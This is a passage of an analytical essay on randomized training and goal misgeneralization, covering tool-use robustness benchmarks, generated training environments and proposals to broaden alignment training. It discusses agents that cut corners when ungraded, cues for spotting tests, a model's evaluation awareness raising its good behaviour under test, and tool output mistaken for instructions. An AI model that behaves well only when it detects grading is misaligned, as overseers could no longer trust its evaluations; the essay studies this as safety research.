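The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the levels. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this explicit by defining a policy's performance as an average over a stated distribution of environments. If the coin is at the right-hand end in all 300 test levels, a perfect score doesn't show how the agent will behave when the coin is elsewhere. Even a varied test can miss a proxy that rarely causes failure. If only one level in 1,024 is distinguishing,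 as in the example with ten evenly split factors, an agent that always pursued the proxy would pass a test of 300 levels about 75% of the time. The 1% bound would be correct even though the agent had the wrong goal.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's behaviour in one environment may not determine its behaviour in another, even if its goal is known. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how patients respond to each. It must then treat patients after another drug has changed their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit all the earlier observations equally well. Under one model, the first treatment now succeeds in 20% of patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%, so an observer can't tell which treatment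 the system will choose.

Their theorem gives a condition under which an observer can at least rule out some choices. Roughly speaking, the condition is easier to meet if the changed variable often took its new value during training. This is another reason to be careful about extending a test result to values that neither training nor testing included.

### Whether the tester needs foresight too

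The reserved-factor test takes its factors from the same list as the training factors, so a factor nobody thought of, such as the ratio of keys to chests, will be missing from both. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Testing an agent on more levels is like studying more patients without studying them for longer or looking more thoroughly.

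Choosing test factors is still easier in several ways. A training factor has to vary often enough to change what the agent learns, whereas one striking failure in a test can reveal a problem. Training needs a reward that is right in every level, but a tester can put the agent in a strange situation and ask people afterwards whether it did the right thing. Strange test levels can't make the agent more cautious or slow its learning, so the tester can use many that would be unsuitable for training. Someone who didn't design the training can also choose the test factors.

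A tester can also learn what to randomize by examining the agent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy, which a person can read, to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy solved the task, but the tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall by keeping an empty space on its left, and not to step into lava. It hadn't learned to get around the lava. Someone who read the tree would know to move the goal and the lava without having predicted this rule. But the environment was already designed to test for misgeneralization, and few large networks are so easy to read.

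Foresight therefore matters less in testing than in training, but a successful test is weaker evidence about unforeseen factors than the number of levels suggests. Suppose a designer draws five factors at random from a long list, and the agent copes with all five in thousands of levels each. The sample size for judging the other factors on the list is still only five. By the same formula, an agent trained without those other factors could still fail on up to 45% of them. The test gives no bound for factors that nobody listed, because they had no chance of being drawn.

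## Randomized training for open-ended and language-model agents

A designer can read CoinRun's level generator and see what it holds constant. For many newer agents, nobody could list every factor that could vary. A language-model agent works in text, calls software tools and takes on whatever its users ask for, and those requests can differ in endless ways. To randomize its training, a designer has to generate whole tasks or environments, and many decisions about what varies are then only implicit in the process that generates them.

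### From lists of factors to building blocks

XLand, which DeepMind presented in 2021, is an early example of an open-ended task space, in which a program can keep producing new kinds of tasks, not only new versions of one task. The researchers supplied objects and relations, such as one object being near another or a player seeing an opponent, and the program combined these into games set in generated 3D worlds. Each agent played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, while an algorithm selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for that agent. The agents could then make progress in games the researchers had kept out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

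The agents received a description of the current goal as part of their input, and the goal changed from game to game. An agent that always ran to one corner, or always went for yellow objects, would have lost reward in many games, without anyone having to list those proxies. But the researchers still chose the objects, the relations and the form of the descriptions. A task that their relations couldn't express never occurred in training, however many games the program produced.

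Language-model agents start with far more knowledge because they have learned from huge amounts of text before anyone trains them to act. They can already tell a coin from a wall and follow an instruction they have never seen. This knowledge also gives them more proxies they could learn instead of the intended goal. A model that can represent the goal of being honest can probably also represent the goal of being honest only when somebody can check, and training in which somebody always checks rewards both equally.

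### Randomizing the world of a tool-using agent

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply domain randomization to language models that call tools. A model receives a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts, and must reply with the right call. The researchers collected 199 such tasks from five existing benchmarks and disturbed them in 22 ways, each tied to a published study or to a bug report from software used to build agents. In one report, a user's typo ended up in the name of a nonexistent tool. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent's software froze.

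The table groups the 22 types by where they enter. The last column gives the typical drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across the 21 models tested.

| Source of the disturbance | Types | Example | Typical drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of requests and descriptions | 4 | A typing error in the request | Under 5 |
| Available tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong arguments | 10 to 20 |
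| Misleading tool metadata | 6 | A tool called "Budget" whose description gives a higher cost | About 40 |
| Runtime errors | 6 | The first call times out | About 30 |

Larger models weren't reliably more robust. In one family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter model on both misleading metadata and runtime errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether randomized training would help a small model with 3 billion parameters. They started from an existing recipe for training it by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 tool-use examples. They replaced every example with a disturbed one, drawing evenly from the first 16 types of disturbance, and changed nothing else in the recipe. They left out the six runtime errors because those occur only when a tool runs, and the training examples were fixed texts. The next table compares the model trained this way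 with the same model before training and after training on the original examples. A gap is the accuracy on undisturbed tasks minus the accuracy on disturbed ones.

| Measure | Before training | Clean examples | Randomized examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Gap on misleading metadata | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.331 |
| Gap on runtime errors | 0.237 | 0.315 | 0.231 |
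| Accuracy on runtime errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Compared with clean training, randomized training narrowed the gap by about 26% on misleading metadata and about 27% on runtime errors, which the model had never seen in training. Zhou and colleagues call the second result their most surprising. It is less striking when compared with the original model, because clean training had widened the runtime-error gap from 0.237 to 0.315 and randomized training brought it back to roughly where it started. Accuracy on runtime errors was about 9 points higher with randomized training than with clean training. A little over half of this made up for what clean training had lost, and the remaining 4 points were an improvement on the original model.

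Including a factor in training also didn't guarantee an improvement. Six of the 16 types involved duplicate or redundant tools, but the gap on those was 0.147 after randomized training and 0.143 after clean training.

Randomized training probably transferred to runtime errors because it made the model more likely to try again after an error. After clean training, the model failed in 808 of the disturbed runs, and in 380 of those it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later. After randomized training, it failed in 702 runs and made no second call in about 240 of them. Failures from calling the wrong tool or using the wrong arguments rose slightly, from 428 to about 462, but enough of the extra attempts succeeded to raise the model's score.

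Persistence isn't always what a designer wants, because in a real system a refusal of permission might be a reason to stop. The benchmark's runtime errors include the standard codes for missing or refused permission, and a model gets full credit for repeating the correct call after receiving one. Every task in the benchmark has a correct tool call, so the results don't show whether a model has learned to recognize temporary faults or has just become more inclined to keep calling tools whatever happens.

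#### When the relevant type is missing from training

Zhou and colleagues also measured more directly how much other variety can make up for a missing factor. They trained two more copies of the model, one with disturbed wording and disturbed sets of tools, and the other with misleading metadata as well. Both copies trained for the same number of steps on 1,881 distinct examples, repeated to make 3,905. They then tested both on 696 tasks with misleading metadata.

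| Training | Accuracy on misleading metadata |
|---|---|
| Clean examples | 18.8% |
| Other disturbances only | 23.0% |
| Other disturbances and misleading metadata | 30.3% |

Other kinds of variety added 4.2 points and including the relevant type added another 7.3, so about 37% of the total gain came without the relevant type. Using the gap between scores on undisturbed and disturbed tasks instead would put that share at 59%, which is too high. The copy trained without misleading metadata also did slightly worse on undisturbed tasks, which narrows the gap without improving performance on disturbed ones.

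This result supports randomizing generously, since a designer who had never thought of misleading metadata would still have gained something. It also supports including the specific factor in training, because most of the gain depended on it. The omitted type was fairly similar to the others, though. Some of the duplicate tools had swapped descriptions, so training already gave the model a reason to read descriptions carefully when choosing between similar tools. Performance on a less closely related factor might have improved less. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.8 points for the first gain, but this reflects only the choice of test tasks. They trained one model per condition, so the interval leaves out differences that a new random seed might cause.

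The experiments are also limited to a small model and single-turn tasks, in which the agent doesn't carry on a long exchange or deal with the results of earlier actions. In a separate test of the cleanly trained model, accuracy after a timeout fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when the timeout could recur on later attempts.

More importantly, the benchmark measures competence rather than goals. The metadata tasks come closest to testing goals, because models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost. Such a model is following a proxy for low cost. But the scorer records only whether the call was correct, so a model that made correct calls for the wrong reason would pass.

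The correct answer isn't always obvious in these tasks. In one, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model calls a tool whose name contains "capital". The benchmark marks this call wrong because it defines the correct tool as an extra one with an abbreviated name. A user who only wanted the answer might not care which tool supplied it. Training on such a case would teach the right preference only if the person who wrote the reward had identified that preference correctly.

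While collecting evidence for the 22 types, Zhou and colleagues found eight more that they didn't include. Among them are tools that report success without doing anything, tools that return outdated information, and text in a tool's output that the model mistakes for an instruction to follow. The last could change an agent's goal as well as its performance. Half of the eight need software that really runs the tools, so the choice of the 22 depended partly on convenience, just as roboticists' choices depend partly on what their simulators let them vary. The list of 22 is based mostly on failures of agents already in use, so it reflects knowledge of deployment, but much of that knowledge came from watching agents fail.

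### Generating environments by fixed rules

A designer can also generate new worlds instead of altering existing tasks. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) does this without a language model. A program generates fictional people, connects them through family and friendship, and fills in templates to produce a short article about each person. A grammar then produces questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?", with chains of up to seven steps. The agent must search the articles to find the answer.

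A program in Prolog, a language for logical inference, works out all the correct answers to each question. The reward measures how well the agent's answer matches them, so no person or language model has to judge it. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score across six search benchmarks, most of them about the real world, rose from 25.5 to 48.4 after it was trained on about 55,000 questions.

When an agent trains on questions about the real world, it can often earn reward by remembering an answer instead of finding it. The invented facts also remove this proxy, because the agent can't remember the hobby of a person whom a program has just made up. Kabra and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions that had the same structure, one with real names and one with invented names. Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 8 points higher on the questions with real names.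 This gap grew to 11 points after training on real questions and vanished after training in the invented worlds.

By the researchers' own scores, the advantage also disappeared for a larger model from the same family. But it fell only from 4.8 to 3.8 points for a model from a second family, and rose from 7.0 to 8.4 for one from a third. The last two changes are small enough to be chance. Although the rules removed the reward for remembering, they didn't make every model equally good at using what it found.

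Adding more variety to these worlds could make the agents worse. Kabra and colleagues created a version in which half the questions included two or three descriptive conditions, such as asking for a friend whose hobby is reading, and expected this to train another skill. But rare hobbies and jobs made the right article easy to find, so agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool instead of breaking it into steps. This shortcut earned reward in the invented worlds but hurt performance on real questions. Although the reward was correct in every case, the added conditions weakened the link between earning it and learning to search.

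### Letting a language model write the environments

Fixed rules produce only the kinds of world that somebody has programmed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, instead have a language model write the environments. Their system, Agent World Model, starts from the names of 100 popular websites and services and works in stages:

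1. It invents scenarios, such as an online shop, and discards near-duplicates.
2. It writes ten tasks that a user might want done in each.
3. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with sample records.
4. It writes the tools through which an agent reads and changes the database.
5. It writes code that checks the database before and after an attempt.

If generated code fails to run, the system sends the error back to the language model to correct. The system produced 1,000 environments with an average of 35 tools each, for about $57 per hundred environments. The researchers trained agents in 526 of them.

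The reward combines two checks. The generated code lists what changed in the database, and a second language model uses that list and the agent's actions to judge whether the agent finished the task. Agents learned less with either check alone. On a benchmark of tool calls, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 after training with only the language-model judge, 60.0 with only the code, and 65.9 with both.

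That is still an imperfect verifier. The researchers had a judge assess each of 100 attempts five times, and its verdicts were mostly consistent, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. Two language models inspected a sample of environments, found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and estimated that the bugs made 11% to 14% of the tasks impossible. Wang and colleagues report a much lower rate of environment errors during training, about 4%.

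Their agents generally improved on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. The number of training environments mattered a great deal, at least for the smallest model. Training in only 10 made it much worse, training in 100 brought large gains, and training in 526 brought more. As with CoinRun's levels, training in only a few environments seems to encourage habits that work only there. The experiment shows that more environments can make an agent more capable, but not whether they settle which goal it pursues.

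### Building environments around observed weaknesses

Other researchers look for failures on purpose, so their methods do depend on knowing how the agent fails. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) first let an agent attempt the kind of tasks they want it to do. A language model compares the successes with the failures and names abilities that the failed attempts lacked, such as finding the right record in a database. The researchers keep an ability if its absence accounts for at least 10% of the failures and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. For each ability they keep, a language model writes a training environment in which success depends mainly on using that ability.

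Each environment comes with a correct solution, so a program can compare the final database with the correct one and check what the agent told the user. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 32.9% to 48.2% on a customer-service benchmark and from 26% to 41% on a benchmark of repairs to real software.

Kang and colleagues also trained the same model with Agent World Model, which raised its customer-service score to 38.4%, while training on a single targeted environment raised it to 40.3%. They present this difference as evidence for targeting, but it amounts to only three of the benchmark's 164 tasks. The result with all four targeted environments is much more convincing. It shows that targeting works well for a known purpose, but it doesn't show that targeting makes agents better in settings nobody has examined.

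*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps an existing environment and changes how the agent interacts with it. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the system can hide the mug in a drawer before the agent starts, remove a shortcut from the agent's available moves, or add a second task afterwards. A language model chooses the changes after watching the agent, then runs the agent again to check that the altered task is useful and still possible. In one example, an agent submitted software repairs without testing them, so the system rejected any repair submitted before a test.

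The method uses the original environment's checker to test whether the agent has succeeded. This avoids errors that a newly generated checker might introduce, but it keeps any gaps in the old one. For example, if the checker tests only whether a clean mug is on the desk, an agent that delivers the mug but breaks a plate on the way will still pass, even when the mug was hidden.

Huang and colleagues' largest reported gain, 9.0 points, came from giving a model written advice drawn from its attempts, without changing its weights. With reinforcement learning, using the altered environments instead of the original ones raised success on familiar types of household task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but success on unfamiliar types fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. The small decline may be due to chance, but it is not evidence that targeting helped beyond the kinds of situation in which somebody had seen the weaknesses.

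The next table compares the four approaches. The models and benchmarks differ, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare across rows.

| Work | Source of the environments | How success is verified | A result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | Fixed rules and templates | A logic program computes the answers | 25.5 to 48.4 on six search benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | A language model | Code checks the database, then a language model judges | 53.8 to 65.9 on tool calls |
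| Kang and colleagues | A language model, from failed attempts | Code compares the result with a correct one | 32.9% to 48.2% in customer service |
| Huang and colleagues | Existing environments, altered after watching the agent | The existing checker | 81.4% to 87.9% in familiar household tasks |

The approaches based on weaknesses can make rare but useful situations common, as regret-based level selection does in games. Like that method, they depend on a reward that is correct in those situations. They can also miss a wrong goal. An agent that pursues a proxy and earns full reward produces no failed attempts, so the comparison in *TRACE* can't detect the problem. The system of Huang and colleagues makes the task harder when an agent always succeeds. It can also block a shortcut, but only if someone or something first recognizes the behaviour as a shortcut despite the agent's perfect scores.

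### What all the environments have in common

Agent World Model's 1,000 environments differ in many obvious ways. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions in the code of different environments, and new scenarios kept adding new topics. But the same process produced every environment. The user is always already logged in, and the databases are tiny, with 129 sample records on average. During training, an attempt lasts at most 20 turns, and a badly formatted tool call ends it at once with a penalty. Measuring how much the environments differ would not reveal any of these shared features.

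The environments contain no tasks that an agent ought to refuse, and the format rule penalizes refusals. This may have done some harm. On tests of whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none is suitable, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think the format rule is the likely cause, but the score hardly changed for a smaller and a larger model, so the explanation is uncertain. Still, as in CoinRun, two possible goals, "use a tool" and "use a tool if one is suitable", call for the same behaviour in every training environment. Going from 526 environments to 526,000 of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these goals.

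A designer who notices this constant can easily vary it by adding requests that no available tool can satisfy. She can also use larger databases and longer attempts. Other shared properties are much harder to vary, and the presence of a grader is probably the hardest. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so something evaluates the agent's behaviour in every episode it learns from.

An agent might do its work properly whenever something grades it and cut corners otherwise. In training it behaves exactly like an agent that always works properly. No training environment distinguishes the two, so neither plain randomization nor a search for high regret can correct the first agent. A designer can vary the position of a coin that is always at the end of the level, but can't simply add ungraded episodes, because an episode without a grade produces no reward to learn from.

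Randomization can still help, because an agent can respond only to what it can observe. It can't see whether a hidden program will later compute a score, so it has to rely on signs of grading, such as a file of tests, a suspiciously small database or a user who never asks for anything unplanned. A designer can vary these signs while still grading every episode. If many training episodes look ungraded, an agent that cuts corners in them will lose reward.

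This works only as far as the signs in training overlap with those in real use. Suppose a company trains an agent with elaborate imitations of customer accounts, but the real accounts contain years of inconsistent notes that no generator reproduces. The agent could tell the two apart by those notes, even though its designers never thought of them as a sign. To make real work look like another variation, a designer would need training episodes that a capable language model can't reliably distinguish from it, which gets harder as models become better at noticing details. Starting training episodes from records of real work could help, but the consequences of the agent's actions would still be simulated, and a task that depends on a response from the outside world might reveal this.

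An agent trained with a grader may still learn the intended goal, because its pretraining on text may favour that goal and because checking for a grader is more complicated than doing the task.

### Broadening alignment training

Some alignment researchers propose applying the same idea to an AI system's values. Developers already train language models to be helpful and honest and to avoid harm, mostly in conversations and fairly small tasks. Under the proposal, they would add much higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to gain power, and how to reason about one's own goals. They would also vary the settings in which these decisions come up, including their length, wording and details. A small share of such examples might be enough to train the model directly on high-stakes choices, so that developers don't have to rely on good behavior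 in conversations carrying over to them.

There is a good argument for including high-stakes decisions in training. Leaving them out resembles always leaving the coin at the right-hand end. A model that defers to people because deference is right and one that defers because little is at stake would behave alike in low-stakes tasks. Training on high-stakes decisions could separate them. Developers wouldn't have to know which model they were getting, though they would need to know how a model ought to act in each scenario.

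Critics point out that nobody knows how to define the full range of situations the examples should cover. The designer of a maze can list every square where the cheese might be, but there is no similar list of ethical situations, and even a large set of examples would cover them thinly. It is also unclear how a model will generalize from the examples. Consistent examples of honesty might teach it to be honest in general, or only in situations that resemble the examples. Training a model to state certain goals may accomplish little if the rest of its training rewards different ones.

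The most worrying objection is that a model may learn that scenarios about escaping human control are tests, because they are rare in ordinary use and often look contrived. Critics cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, as evidence. They argue that Anthropic had tried training of roughly this kind and that it raised the model's evaluation awareness, its tendency to recognize when somebody is testing it.

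Anthropic's system card for the model, which describes the company's safety tests, supports much of this. According to the card, the model recognized many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found that internal representations related to recognizing artificial scenarios had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on noticing the test, although Anthropic still concluded that the model was better aligned than its predecessors.

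The objection's causal claim, that training on many artificial scenarios makes a model better at spotting tests, is harder to establish. A model could also improve because it is more capable or has read more about AI evaluations. Comparing the same model at an earlier and a later stage of one training run can't separate the effect of the scenarios from everything else that happened in between. Measuring that effect would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the broader set of artificial scenarios and one without, and comparing how often each recognizes a test.

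Even if the objection is right about the cause, developers should not necessarily leave important decisions out of training. The problem may be how the training examples paired stakes with realism. If every high-stakes decision appears in a contrived setting and nearly every ordinary request in a realistic one, a contrived setting identifies the high-stakes decisions, just as the camera's position identified the task in Xing and colleagues' robot experiments. A model that behaves well only when a setting looks contrived would then earn full reward on every high-stakes example.

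Developers could weaken that link by putting mundane requests into contrived settings and serious choices into settings that look like everyday work. For example, an agent tidying a company's files might come across a password that would give it more access than it needs. Realistic high-stakes examples like this are usually much harder to write than contrived ones, but they matter most, because an agent that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested loses reward only in training episodes it mistakes for real work. Developers could also reserve some kinds of scenarios for testing the trained agent.
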